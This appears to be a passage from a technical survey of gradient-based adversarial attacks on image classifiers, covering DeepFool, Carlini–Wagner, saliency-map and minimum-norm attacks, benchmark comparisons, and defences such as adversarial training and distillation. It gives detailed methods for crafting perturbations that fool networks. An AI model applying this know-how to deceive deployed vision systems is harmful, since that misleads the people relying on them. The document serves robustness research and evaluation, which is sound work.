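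They describe searching for the minimum $c$ that succeeds, but $c$ multiplies the distortion here, so the largest successful value gives the smallest perturbation. The minimum is right for later attacks, which multiply the loss by the constant instead. The penalty method would find the exact answer for a convex loss, but the loss of a deep network is not convex, so the result is an approximation.

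### DeepFool

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) does not use the constant. Its attack relies on the fact that the smallest perturbation can be computed exactly when the logits are linear.

Let $y$ be the class that the network predicts for the original image. For every other class $k$, write $m_k = z_y - z_k$ for the lead of class $y$ over class $k$, and $w_k = \nabla_x z_k - \nabla_x z_y$ for the direction that closes this lead fastest. A perturbation $\delta$ reaches the boundary between the two classes when $w_k \cdot \delta = m_k$. Among perturbations of a given length, the product $w_k \cdot \delta$ is largest when $\delta$ points along $w_k$, where it equals $\|w_k\|_2 \|\delta\|_2$. The distance to the boundary and the shortest perturbation that reaches it are therefore

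$$d_k = \frac{m_k}{\|w_k\|_2}, \qquad \delta_k = \frac{m_k}{\|w_k\|_2^2}\, w_k.$$

In the earlier three-class example, the point $(2, 1)$ has logits 2, 1 and −3, and the formulas give the following:

| Class $k$ | Lead of class 1 | $w_k$ | Distance $d_k$ | Point reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | (−1, 1) | $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$ | (1.5, 1.5) |
| 3 | 5 | (−2, −1) | $5/\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$ | (0, 0) |

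Class 2 is nearer, so DeepFool steps to $(1.5, 1.5)$, where classes 1 and 2 tie. To get past the tie, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues lengthen the perturbation by 2%. This moves the point to $(1.49, 1.51)$, where the classifier predicts class 2.

For an $L_\infty$ distance, the attacker divides the lead by $\|w_k\|_1$ instead. The distances become 0.5 and 5/3, which are the thresholds the sign steps had to pass in this example.

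In a deep network the logits are only roughly linear, so the attack repeats the calculation:

1. Compute the logits and their input gradients at the current point.
2. Work out the distance to every linearised boundary and pick the nearest.
3. Step to that boundary.
4. Stop if the prediction has changed, and otherwise return to step 1.

With two classes, DeepFool amounts to Newton's method for finding where a function equals zero. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call the procedure greedy and offer no guarantee that it finds the smallest perturbation. Each step takes the shortest route from the current point, and nothing pulls the search back towards the original image, so the total perturbation can be longer than necessary. Where the boundary is smooth and the pixel limits do not interfere, the shortest perturbation meets the boundary at a right angle. *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) adds a projection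 step to bring DeepFool's perturbation closer to the shortest one.

DeepFool is non-targeted by design. It recomputes the nearest boundary at every step and stops as soon as the label changes, so the attacker cannot choose the resulting class. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) states that DeepFool cannot handle the targeted case.

An attacker could try to adapt this method by always stepping to the boundary of one chosen class, but that step may not reach the target class. A non-targeted attack needs only the smallest of the distances $d_k$, while a target class has to beat all the others at once. If the three-class example starts from $(2, 1.5)$ instead, the shortest step to the boundary between classes 1 and 3 has length 2.46 and ends at $(-0.2, 0.4)$. The logits there are −0.2, 0.4 and −0.2, so the classifier predicts class 2. The nearest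 point where class 3 ties with both other classes is $(0, 0)$, at a distance of 2.5, and the formula for a single boundary does not give it.

### The Carlini–Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner returned to the penalty method and reconsidered each part of it. Their attack solves

$$\min_\delta \; \|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot f(x + \delta),$$

where $f$ is a function that is zero or negative exactly when the attack has succeeded. They tried seven versions of $f$ and settled on a hinge, a function that falls in proportion to the remaining gap and then goes flat. For a target class $t$ it is

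$$f(x') = \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} z_i - z_t,\; -\kappa\right).$$

The usual non-targeted form, which Rony and colleagues write out, uses the lead of the original class $y$:

$$f(x') = \max\left(z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i,\; -\kappa\right).$$

At the point $(2, 1)$, the targeted function is 5 for class 3 and 1 for class 2. The non-targeted function is also 1 because class 2 is the runner-up.

The confidence parameter $\kappa$ controls how far past the decision boundary the attack goes. At $\kappa = 0$, the function becomes flat once the target's logit equals the highest other logit, and the optimiser then only reduces the size of the perturbation. At $\kappa = 10$, the function becomes flat only once the target's logit leads by 10, which requires a larger perturbation and makes the network more confident in its error.

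Carlini and Wagner's attack uses the target's logit rather than its probability because one value of $c$ can then balance the two terms throughout the search. The logit rises in a nearly straight line between the original image and the adversarial one. One of the rejected candidates, $\max(0.5 - p_t, 0)$, uses the target's probability, which hardly changes with the pixels near the original image. The optimiser therefore doesn't move unless $c$ is enormous, and in Carlini and Wagner's tests the average $c$ for this candidate was a million. Once the image starts to change, the gradient grows exponentially, and with the same $c$ this term far outweighs the distance term.

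Carlini and Wagner apply the same explanation to cross-entropy, which gave perturbations about a quarter larger than the hinge did for random targets on MNIST. The explanation fits less well there because, with the target as the label, the cross-entropy gradient at the target's logit is $p_t - 1$, which is close to −1 at the start rather than tiny. Cross-entropy more likely does worse because it never goes flat. It still rewards extra confidence after the attack has succeeded, and the optimiser adds distortion to gain that confidence.

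**Keeping the pixels valid.** An optimiser could clip the pixels after every step, but this interferes with methods that remember earlier steps, such as momentum. It could also clip them inside the function $f$, but then a pixel pushed far beyond the limit has a gradient of zero and may never come back. Carlini and Wagner instead introduce a new variable $w$ for each pixel and set

$$x'_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tanh(w_i) + 1\right).$$

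The hyperbolic tangent always lies between −1 and 1, so $x'_i$ always lies between 0 and 1, whatever value the optimiser gives to $w_i$. The full attack minimises

$$\left\|\tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh(w)+1) - x\right\|_2^2 + c \cdot f\left(\tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh(w)+1)\right)$$

over $w$, with no constraint left. A side effect is that $x'_i$ changes at a rate of $2x'_i(1 - x'_i)$ as $w_i$ changes, so pixels that are almost black or almost white respond slowly.

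**Choosing the constant.** The three-class example shows what $c$ does. With class 2 as the target, $\kappa = 0$ and no pixel limits, the attack minimises

$$\delta_1^2 + \delta_2^2 + c \cdot \max(1 + \delta_1 - \delta_2,\; 0).$$

For $c$ below 1, the solution is $\delta = (-c/2,\ c/2)$. At $c = 0.5$, the attack stops at $(1.75, 1.25)$, where the network still predicts class 1. At $c = 1$, it reaches the tie at $(1.5, 1.5)$, where DeepFool's step also ended. A larger $c$ changes nothing because the hinge is flat beyond that point. With class 3 as the target, the attack needs $c = 2$ to reach a tie.

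In a real network, too large a $c$ does lead to larger perturbations, because the first steps move in whichever direction lowers $f$ fastest, even if that adds more distance than necessary. When Carlini and Wagner varied $c$ on MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded below 0.1, and above 1 it always succeeded but found larger perturbations. They therefore look for the smallest $c$ that works. The resulting distance was within 5% of the best achievable 70% of the time, and within 30% of it 98% of the time.

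The search takes 20 rounds of bisection. Each round runs up to 10,000 steps of Adam, an optimiser that adapts its step size for each variable, so attacking one image with one target can take 200,000 gradient computations. Finally, Carlini and Wagner round the pixels to whole numbers from 0 to 255. Because the perturbations are so small, rounding undoes some of them. When that happens, Carlini and Wagner adjust one pixel value at a time until the attack works again.

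An $L_\infty$ version needs a different distance term. The $L_\infty$ norm depends only on the largest change, so its gradient does not limit the changes to other pixels. If two pixels have nearly equal changes, the optimiser can alternate between them, shrinking one while the other grows, without making progress. Carlini and Wagner replace the norm with $\sum_i \max(\delta_i - \tau, 0)$, which penalises every change above a threshold $\tau$. They start with $\tau = 1$ and lower it by 10% whenever all the changes are below it.

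### Changing as few pixels as possible

The $L_0$ norm counts changed pixels, so an attack can't minimize it by following its gradient. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) introduce the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which uses the network's gradients to choose which pixels to change, then changes those pixels a lot. The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives $\partial F_j / \partial x_i$ of every output $F_j$ with respect to every input $x_i$.

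For a target class $t$, the saliency map gives each pixel a score:

$$S_i = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \dfrac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_i} < 0 \ \text{ or } \ \displaystyle\sum_{j \neq t} \dfrac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_i} > 0, \\[2ex] \dfrac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_i} \left| \displaystyle\sum_{j \neq t} \dfrac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_i} \right| & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A pixel scores highly if brightening it raises the target class's output and lowers the combined output of the other classes. A second map, with the signs reversed, is used to choose pixels to darken.

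Few single pixels pass both tests, so Papernot and colleagues score pairs. A pixel with a derivative as high as 5 for the target still fails if the derivatives for the other classes add up to 0.1, but pairing it with a pixel that lowers the other classes can offset that sum. In their MNIST experiments, the attack takes the best pair, raises both pixels to full intensity and recomputes the Jacobian. It stops when the network predicts the target, when it has changed the permitted number of pixels, or when no usable pixels remain. Scoring every pair is impractical for large images, since an ImageNet photograph of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 colour values and about 36 billion pairs. Carlini and Wagner could not run the attack at that size.

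The saliency map is based on the assumption that classes compete. If the outputs $F_j$ are softmax probabilities, they add up to one, so whatever raises the target must lower the others by the same total. Any pixel that helps the target therefore meets the condition on the other classes, and its score is $(\partial F_t / \partial x_i)^2$. A pixel can have derivatives of 5 and 0.1 only if the attack uses logits, as the standard version does according to Carlini and Wagner.

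In a network with a separate sigmoid for each label, raising one label's score does not force the others down. Suppose brightening a pixel raises the scores for both "bicycle" and "person" and leaves the other scores unchanged. The map for "bicycle" excludes this pixel, even though an attacker who wants to add "bicycle" and doesn't mind also adding "person" could use it.

Carlini and Wagner's $L_0$ attack shrinks the set of pixels it can change, whereas JSMA grows it. It starts with every pixel free to change and runs the $L_2$ attack. It then multiplies each pixel's change by the gradient of $f$ at that pixel to estimate how much the change contributed. It fixes the pixel that contributed least at its original value and reruns the $L_2$ attack on the rest. It repeats this until the $L_2$ attack fails, then keeps the last set of pixels that worked. Each round starts from the previous solution,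 since removing one pixel seldom changes the solution much.

### Faster searches

Much of the computation in the Carlini–Wagner attack goes into searching for $c$, and no single value works for all images. On MNIST, Rony and colleagues found that the best $c$ ranged from $2^{-11}$ to $2^5$, a factor of more than 65,000. Later attacks mostly eliminate the constant.

Rony and colleagues' method, decoupled direction and norm (DDN), replaces the penalty with a radius that changes at every step. The attack takes a gradient step on the cross-entropy loss and then rescales the perturbation to length $\epsilon_k$. If the current image fools the network, the next radius shrinks to $(1 - \gamma)\epsilon_k$, and if not, it grows to $(1 + \gamma)\epsilon_k$, where $\gamma$ is a small constant. The perturbed image soon stays near the decision boundary, while the gradient steps move it towards parts of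 the boundary closer to the original image. As few as 100 steps can be enough. The method works for both non-targeted and targeted attacks, with the sign of the gradient step reversed for targeted ones.

*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019) introduces the fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB), which corrects DeepFool's tendency to drift away from the original image. Like DeepFool, FAB linearises the boundaries, but it averages two projections onto the nearest one, from the current point and from the original image. DeepFool ignores the pixel limits until it clips the result, which can pull the image back off the boundary, whereas FAB finds the closest valid image on the linearised boundary. Each time FAB succeeds, it moves the image 10% of the way back to the original and continues searching. Like DeepFool, it has no step size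 to tune. Multiplying all the logits by 100 doesn't affect it, because the leads and gradients grow by the same factor and their ratio stays the same.

*Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) extends DDN's changing radius to the $L_0$, $L_1$ and $L_\infty$ norms. DDN rescales every perturbation to exactly the current radius, which hampers the search when only a few pixels may change. The fast minimum-norm attack (FMN) rescales a perturbation only if it is larger than the radius. Until its first success, FMN sets the radius with DeepFool's formula, the lead divided by the size of the gradient. Its loss is the difference between logits instead of cross-entropy, and changing the sign of that loss makes the attack targeted. Pintor and colleagues note that FAB has no targeted option. The version of FAB called targeted aims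 at several candidate classes in turn to find a closer non-targeted error.

For the $L_0$ norm, Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, replace the count of changed values with a smooth function that does have a gradient:

$$\hat{\ell}_0(\delta) = \sum_i \frac{\delta_i^2}{\delta_i^2 + \sigma}.$$

With the paper's setting of $\sigma = 0.001$, a change of 0.5 counts as 0.996 of a changed value, a change of 0.1 as 0.91 and a change of 0.01 as 0.09. Gradient descent on this function leaves many tiny, nonzero changes, so after every step the attack resets all changes below a threshold to zero. It raises the threshold while the image fools the network and lowers it otherwise. The attack is non-targeted and has no trade-off constant to search for.

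Each of these papers reports that its method is faster than earlier ones, finds smaller perturbations, or both. *AttackBench* (2024) finds such comparisons unreliable, because new attacks usually beat old ones under set-ups, settings and numbers of gradient computations that differ from paper to paper. It gives all attacks the same maximum number of passes through the network and measures how close each comes to the best result any of them found.

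Scionis and colleagues build on this measure to choose combinations of attacks for each norm. For $L_0$, the combinations rely mostly on σ-zero. For $L_\infty$, they rely on repeated runs of a minimum-norm version of Auto-PGD from random starting points, plus a single run of FMN. DDN was available for $L_2$, but the selection procedure chose newer methods instead. Several combinations also include targeted runs, aimed in turn at the wrong classes in which the network is most confident. Any misclassification counts as a success in these runs, even if the predicted class is not the target.

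## White-box tests on undefended multiclass networks

Most of the evidence that gradient-based attacks work, both targeted and non-targeted, comes from papers written between 2014 and 2016 that tested them on undefended networks. The best attacks succeeded on every image for any target class, so perturbation sizes are more informative than success rates. Targeted attacks usually required larger perturbations than non-targeted ones, and how much larger depended on the target class, the norm and the number of classes.

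### One step and many steps

With an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.25, the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues made a shallow softmax classifier misclassify 99.9% of the MNIST test images. A deeper maxout network misclassified 89.4%, but its average confidence in its errors was higher, at 97.6% against 79.3%. On CIFAR-10, a budget of 0.1 produced an error rate of 87.15%.

These are large budgets by later standards. A budget of 0.25 lets every pixel move a quarter of the way from black to white. Goodfellow and colleagues justify it by pointing out that MNIST pixels are nearly all either ink or blank, so people can still read the digits. Their CIFAR-10 budget applies to rescaled images, so it can't be compared directly with the 8/255 used in later papers.

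On ImageNet, a one-step attack was much less reliable. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* reports that error rates stayed between 63% and 69% as the budget rose from 2 to 32 on the 0–255 scale. The network, Inception v3, misclassifies about 22% of unaltered images. Kurakin and colleagues tested the one-step attack on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and found that accuracy approached zero only at a budget of about 128, where the noise makes the images unrecognisable to people too.

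The table gives the accuracy of Inception v3, in per cent, under three other attacks from *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*.

| Attack | No attack | Budget 2 | Budget 4 | Budget 8 | Budget 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step towards the least likely class | 78.4 | 30.8 | 27.2 | 27.2 | 29.5 |
| Many steps away from the true class | 78.3 | 31.4 | 28.1 | 26.4 | 25.9 |
| Many steps towards the least likely class | 78.3 | 23.3 | 5.5 | 1.8 | 0.7 |

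Doubling the budget from 8 to 16 made the one-step attack slightly less effective. The attack always uses its whole budget, so a larger budget moves the image further in a direction that was only right near the starting point.

The other two rows are more surprising. At a budget of 16, the non-targeted attack left 25.9% of the images correctly classified and the targeted attack left 0.7%, even though a perfect non-targeted search could never do worse than a targeted one. So for about a quarter of the images, adversarial examples existed within the budget but the non-targeted attack failed to find them.

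Top-five accuracy counts an image as correct if the true class is among the network's five most probable classes. Under the non-targeted attack it was 28.8%, barely higher than the 25.9% for first place alone, so for nearly all images the attack either pushed the true class out of the top five or failed to move it from first place. A possible cause is that the search gets stuck on some images. The cross-entropy gradient nearly vanishes when a network is almost certain of the true class, but it stays large when the label in the loss is a very unlikely class. However, a sign step ignores the size of the gradient unless it rounds to exactly zero, so this explanation is only a guess.

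All three rows count misclassifications. They don't record how often the network assigned an image to the least likely class, so the success rate for the targeted goal can't be calculated from them.

### Turning one digit into another

Papernot and colleagues tested targeted attacks by using their saliency map attack on LeNet, an early convolutional network for handwritten digits. They tried to make LeNet classify each of 30,000 MNIST images as each of the nine other digits, for a total of 270,000 attacks. Each attack could change up to 14.5% of the pixels, or about 112 of the 784. The attacks produced the chosen digit 97.1% of the time, and the successful ones changed 32 pixels on average.

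Images of the digits 1, 7 and 9 were easy to get misclassified, while images of 0, 2 and 8 were hard. In targeted attacks, 0, 8 and 9 were easy targets, but 1 and 7 were very hard. Reaching 1 also required changing the most pixels.

The digits 1 and 7 were probably hard to reach partly because the attack in this experiment could only brighten pixels, which on MNIST means adding ink, and these two digits contain little ink. Adding strokes to a 1 until it passes for an 8 is easier than turning an 8 into a 1. A version that could only darken pixels succeeded just 64.7% of the time in a smaller test of 9,000 attacks.

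Carlini and Wagner's attacks can increase or decrease pixel values, and the hard cases were different. When Carlini and Wagner altered one example of each digit to be classified as every other digit, the most visible distortion came from getting a 7 classified as a 6. They also repeated an experiment by Papernot and colleagues that started from a blank image and targeted each digit in turn. The original results included a recognisable 0, 2, 3 and 5, but the stronger attacks produced no recognisable digits, so an attack could succeed without the image visibly resembling its target.

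Papernot and colleagues also tracked the class probabilities during the attacks. For pairs of digits that needed many changes, most of the extra changes were needed to move the image out of its original class. After that, reaching the target class took about the same number of changes for every pair.

### How much more a chosen class costs

DeepFool was the early benchmark for small non-targeted perturbations. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared it with two earlier attacks by dividing the $L_2$ length of each perturbation by that of the image. On Network in Network, a CIFAR-10 network, the average ratio was 2.3% for DeepFool, 2.4% for the L-BFGS attack and 12% for the fast gradient sign method. DeepFool took 1.1 seconds per image and L-BFGS took more than 50. On GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network, the ratio was 0.19% for DeepFool and 4.7% for the fast gradient sign method.

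The comparison with the fast gradient sign method exaggerates DeepFool's advantage. DeepFool found a separate perturbation size for each image, whereas the sign method had to use a single size for all images, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them. The sign method's step is also designed for the $L_\infty$ norm. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured perturbations in that norm on four MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, DeepFool's were two to three times smaller, compared with about 3.5 to 5 times smaller in the $L_2$ norm.

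Carlini and Wagner then found even smaller perturbations. For the easiest target class, which stands in for a non-targeted attack, their $L_2$ attack produced perturbations with an average length of 1.36 on MNIST, 0.17 on CIFAR-10 and 0.32 on ImageNet, compared with 2.11, 0.85 and 0.91 for DeepFool. Their experiments also give the clearest measurements of how much larger the perturbation must be when the attacker chooses the class. They attacked 1,000 images from each dataset and reported the average perturbation for the easiest target, a random one and the hardest.

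Their attacks succeeded every time, with these average sizes:

| Images | Norm | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target | Hardest ÷ easiest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | $L_0$ (pixels) | 8.5 | 16 | 33 | 3.9 |
| MNIST | $L_2$ | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 | 1.9 |
| MNIST | $L_\infty$ | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 1.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | $L_0$ (pixels) | 5.9 | 13 | 24 | 4.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | $L_2$ | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 3.0 |
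| CIFAR-10 | $L_\infty$ | 0.0092 | 0.013 | 0.019 | 2.1 |
| ImageNet | $L_0$ (pixels) | 48 | 410 | 5,200 | 108 |
| ImageNet | $L_2$ | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 | 6.9 |
| ImageNet | $L_\infty$ | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.01 | 2.5 |

In the $L_2$ norm, the perturbation for a random target was 1.3 times as large as for the easiest target on MNIST and three times as large on ImageNet. The gap between targets is widest when the attacker tries to change as few pixels as possible. On ImageNet, the attack changed 48 of about 89,000 pixels for the easiest target and 5,200, or nearly 6% of the image, for the hardest.

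Some of these ratios need adjusting. The CIFAR-10 network was only 80% accurate, so about a fifth of its images needed no change to reach the easiest target. If those images count as zeros, the average for the rest is about 0.21 instead of 0.17, and the hardest target requires about 2.4 times as much change as the easiest instead of 3 times. On ImageNet, Carlini and Wagner used only images that the network classified correctly, but they sampled 100 of the 999 wrong classes. The full set probably contains both easier and harder targets, which would make the true spread wider.

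The ImageNet ratio for $L_\infty$ is also too low. Carlini and Wagner round pixel values, so the smallest possible change is 1/255, or about 0.004, and the average for the easiest target is exactly that. It might have been smaller without rounding. They write that their attack can produce any desired label by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel, but the averages for random and hardest targets, about 1.5 and 2.5 steps on the 0–255 scale, suggest that many targets needed slightly more.

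They ran the gradient sign attacks on the same images. The one-step version had no limit on its budget, so it failed on an image only if no step size worked. The percentages below show how often each version reached its target.

| Attack | Images | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sign step | MNIST | 100% | 42% | 0% |
| One sign step | CIFAR-10 | 99% | 51% | 1% |
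| One sign step | ImageNet | 100% | 2% | 0% |
| Many sign steps | MNIST | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Many sign steps | CIFAR-10 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Many sign steps | ImageNet | 100% | 99% | 98% |

A single step was therefore enough to cause an error, but not a specific one, at least with 1,000 classes. Its perfect score on ImageNet in Carlini and Wagner's tests seems inconsistent with its error rate of 63% to 69% in Kurakin and colleagues' tests, but Carlini and Wagner allowed more attempts per image. Their table labels the result "untargeted", but their text describes taking the easiest of 100 sampled targets. The attack could therefore try 100 directions for each image at every step size, whereas Kurakin and colleagues allowed one direction and one size.

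The iterative sign attack did nearly as well as Carlini and Wagner's attack, and on CIFAR-10 it found smaller $L_\infty$ perturbations for the easiest target (0.0078 compared with 0.0092). With full access, a simple method could therefore make an undefended network predict almost any class.

More recently, Liang, Liu and Pun (2026) treated this as settled in *OTI*, writing that access to the full gradient allows "nearly perfect attacks". They found that images with small objects and weak textures tend to be the easiest to attack, although they measured this mostly with attacks computed on a different network from the one under test.

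### A comparison under one query limit

*AttackBench* tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks under the same conditions, drawing them from six software libraries and the original code of the attacks' inventors. Each implementation could make at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, or about 1,000 gradient steps. The test used the whole CIFAR-10 test set and 5,000 ImageNet images. It counted any wrong class as a success, so it has no results for targeted attacks.

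To see how the scoring works, suppose the smallest distances that any implementation found for four correctly classified images are 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.1, which average 0.6. Another attack finds 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.3. The benchmark cuts off distances at 1.1, the budget at which the best results have fooled the network on every image, so the second attack's average is 0.675. Its score is

$$\frac{1.1 - 0.675}{1.1 - 0.6} = 0.85,$$

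or 85%. An attack that matches the best known distance for every image scores 100%. These are the top attacks for three of the norms:

| Norm | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| $L_0$ | σ-zero, 98.4% | σ-zero, 99.8% |
| $L_2$ | DDN and Auto-PGD, 92.9% each | DDN, 98.6% |
| $L_\infty$ | Targeted Auto-PGD, 97.6% | Targeted Auto-PGD, 99.2% |

The targeted version of Auto-PGD aims at several wrong classes in turn and keeps the best result. The extra targets made almost no difference on CIFAR-10 because the ordinary version already scored 97.5%.

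The older methods did badly. On CIFAR-10 in the $L_\infty$ norm, the fast gradient sign method scored 62.9% and DeepFool 46.8%. Both need little computation. DeepFool used about 130 forward passes per image, but unused passes do not improve the score. The limit of 2,000 passes also disadvantages the Carlini–Wagner attack, which runs a long search for the constant $c$ and missed the top five in every norm. None of the attacks that took first place used a fixed step size.

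Implementations of the same attack sometimes differed more than different attacks did. On ImageNet in the $L_\infty$ norm, Auto-PGD scored 97% in one library and 39.1% in the original code. The library's default loss was based on differences between logits, while the original code used cross-entropy. On CIFAR-10 in the $L_1$ norm, which adds up the absolute changes to all the pixels, the original Auto-PGD scored 90.9% and another library's version scored about 26%. The library version made five random starts instead of one and ran out of passes before it could try smaller budgets. With no limit on passes, the extra starts would probably have helped.

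The scores are averages over several networks, and only one of the five CIFAR-10 networks and one of the four ImageNet networks had no defence. An attack that does well against defended networks can therefore rank above one that is better on undefended networks. A score near 100% also does not mean that an attack finds the smallest possible perturbations, since each attack is compared only with the best result from the attacks in the test.

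### When an attack fails

If an attack fails on an image, an adversarial example may still exist. *AttackBench* set no limit on the perturbation, so an attacker could replace the whole image, and every image therefore had an adversarial version. One implementation of DeepFool still succeeded on only 84.9% of the CIFAR-10 images in the $L_2$ norm, and the $L_\infty$ version of the Carlini–Wagner attack on 86.2%. The failures came from the attacks or the limit on passes through the network.

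Stopping an attack too early can have the same effect. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, attacked 42 pretrained image networks on a 100-class version of ImageNet, with an $L_2$ budget of 0.25. They counted an image as surviving if the true class stayed ahead of its original runner-up. For ViT-B/16, 60.1% of the correctly classified images survived PGD with 10 steps, but only 8.4% survived 200 steps. For DINO ViT-S/16, the survival rate fell by just 2 percentage points. Both attacks had the same budget, so the longer one only searched more thoroughly.

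The survival rate after 10 steps did not predict which networks would collapse. Its rank correlation with the later loss was −0.006, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. A better predictor, with a rank correlation of 0.811, was how much further 10 steps reduced the true class's lead than a single step did, relative to the reduction that a linear approximation predicts. Researchers have an incentive to stop early, since going from 10 steps to 200 raised the computing time from about 2 GPU-hours to 41. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues point out that the risk of overestimating robustness is greater for networks with defences, because many defences have appeared to work by making gradient-based attacks fail, and more rigorous tests then broke them.

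A high success rate is a limited measure of danger because these tests give the attacker the network's weights and exact control over every pixel, which someone attacking a system in use may not have. Kurakin and colleagues used a network's weights to compute adversarial images, but gave up exact control over the pixels by printing the images on an office printer and photographing them with a phone, without carefully controlling the light or the angle. The network still misclassified a large fraction of the photographs.

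## White-box tests on defended networks

Many defences that seemed to remove adversarial examples had only made them harder for attacks to find. Adversarial training is the main defence that has held up, though its results also get worse when it is tested with better attacks.

### Training on adversarial examples

Instead of lowering the loss on the training images themselves, adversarial training looks for weights $\theta$ that give a low loss on the worst permitted version of each image:

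$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \epsilon} L(x+\delta, y; \theta) \right].$$

The inner maximum is the non-targeted attack, and the outer minimum is training. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed this kind of training, and Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD) for the inner problem. For each batch of images, the training program attacks the current network, computes the weight gradient on the perturbed images and updates the weights to reduce the loss. The next batch needs new attacks because the network has changed.

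Adversarial training takes much more computation than ordinary training. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) follows the common practice of running ten attack steps for every weight update, so each update needs about eleven gradient computations instead of one. Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on unaltered images. The paper's adversarially trained ResNet-18 classified 85% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 91.6% for an undefended ResNet-18 in the experiments of Zou and colleagues.

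The inner attack is non-targeted because a network that resists every non-targeted attack also resists every targeted one. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, note that researchers usually report targeted results for a new attack and non-targeted results for a new defence, which is the harder task in each case.

Because PGD only approximates the inner maximum, training can lower the loss without making the network robust. The network becomes robust if training moves the decision boundary away from the images, but not if it only makes the gradients misleading for the attack.

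### Distillation and the vanishing gradient

Defensive distillation, an early defence, shows that a network can seem robust because its gradients mislead attacks. It trains one network with its logits divided by a "temperature", for instance 100, before the softmax. A second network then learns to reproduce the first one's probabilities at the same temperature, and is used with the temperature set back to 1. In its original evaluation, distillation cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner's targeted and non-targeted attacks, which work on logits, later succeeded on every image.

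The second network learns logits large enough to be useful after division by 100, and in use nothing divides them. It becomes extremely confident, which ruins the cross-entropy gradient. If every logit is multiplied by $c$, the input gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{i \neq y} c\,p_i \left(\nabla_x z_i - \nabla_x z_y\right),$$

where the $p_i$ are the probabilities computed from the multiplied logits. The factor $c\,p_i$ sets how strongly the attack pushes towards class $i$. For the photograph with logits of 3 for "bicycle", the true class, 2 for "person" and 1 for "vehicle", these factors are:

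| Logits multiplied by | Probability of "bicycle" | Push towards "person" | Push towards "vehicle" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.033 | 0.030 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.00045 | 0.00000002 |
| 100 | 1, to 43 decimal places | $3.7 \times 10^{-42}$ | $1.4 \times 10^{-85}$ |

The four networks differ only in what an attacker can see of them. They make the same prediction for every possible image, so they have the same adversarial examples.

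Part of the damage comes from rounding in 32-bit arithmetic, where adding anything smaller than about $6 \times 10^{-8}$ to 1 gives 1. Once the true class's logit leads the others by about 17, its computed probability is therefore exactly 1, and its entry in the logit gradient, $p_y - 1$, is exactly 0. The attack still pushes the wrong classes' logits up but no longer pushes the true class's logit down. At a lead of about 104, the wrong classes' probabilities also round to 0, so the whole gradient is 0 and a sign step leaves the image unchanged.

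Multiplying the logits also changes the direction of the gradient, even in exact arithmetic. At a multiplier of 0.1, the attack pushes almost equally towards "person" and "vehicle", but at 10 it pushes about 22,000 times harder towards "person". If "vehicle" is the only class the attacker can reach within the budget, the attack on the more confident network may never reach it.

### Losses that don't depend on the scale

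The margin loss, $\max_{i \neq y} z_i - z_y$, avoids both problems because its gradient contains no probabilities. Multiplying the logits by 100 makes this gradient 100 times larger but does not change its signs, so a sign step stays the same.

The size of the loss still depends on the scale. That matters for attacks that weigh the loss against something else, as the Carlini–Wagner attack weighs it against distortion. Croce and Hein removed this dependence with the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss. If $z_{(1)} \geq z_{(2)} \geq z_{(3)}$ are the three largest logits, it is

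$$\text{DLR}(x, y) = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}.$$

For the photograph this gives $-(3-2)/(3-1) = -0.5$, and the value stays the same if all the logits are multiplied by 100 or reduced by 4. The denominator uses the third-largest logit because with the second-largest the ratio would be −1 for every correctly classified image, so the attack would have no gradient to follow.

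The denominator makes the attack lower the logit of the third-ranked class, "vehicle", whereas cross-entropy raises it. At the photograph's logits, the loss has gradients of 0.5 for "person", −0.25 for "bicycle" and −0.25 for "vehicle". This is harmless if the attack can change the prediction to "person", but unhelpful if "vehicle" is the easier error.

For a targeted attack, Croce and Hein replace the numerator with $z_y - z_t$, the true class's lead over the target. The denominator becomes $z_{(1)} - (z_{(3)} + z_{(4)})/2$, so this version needs at least four classes.

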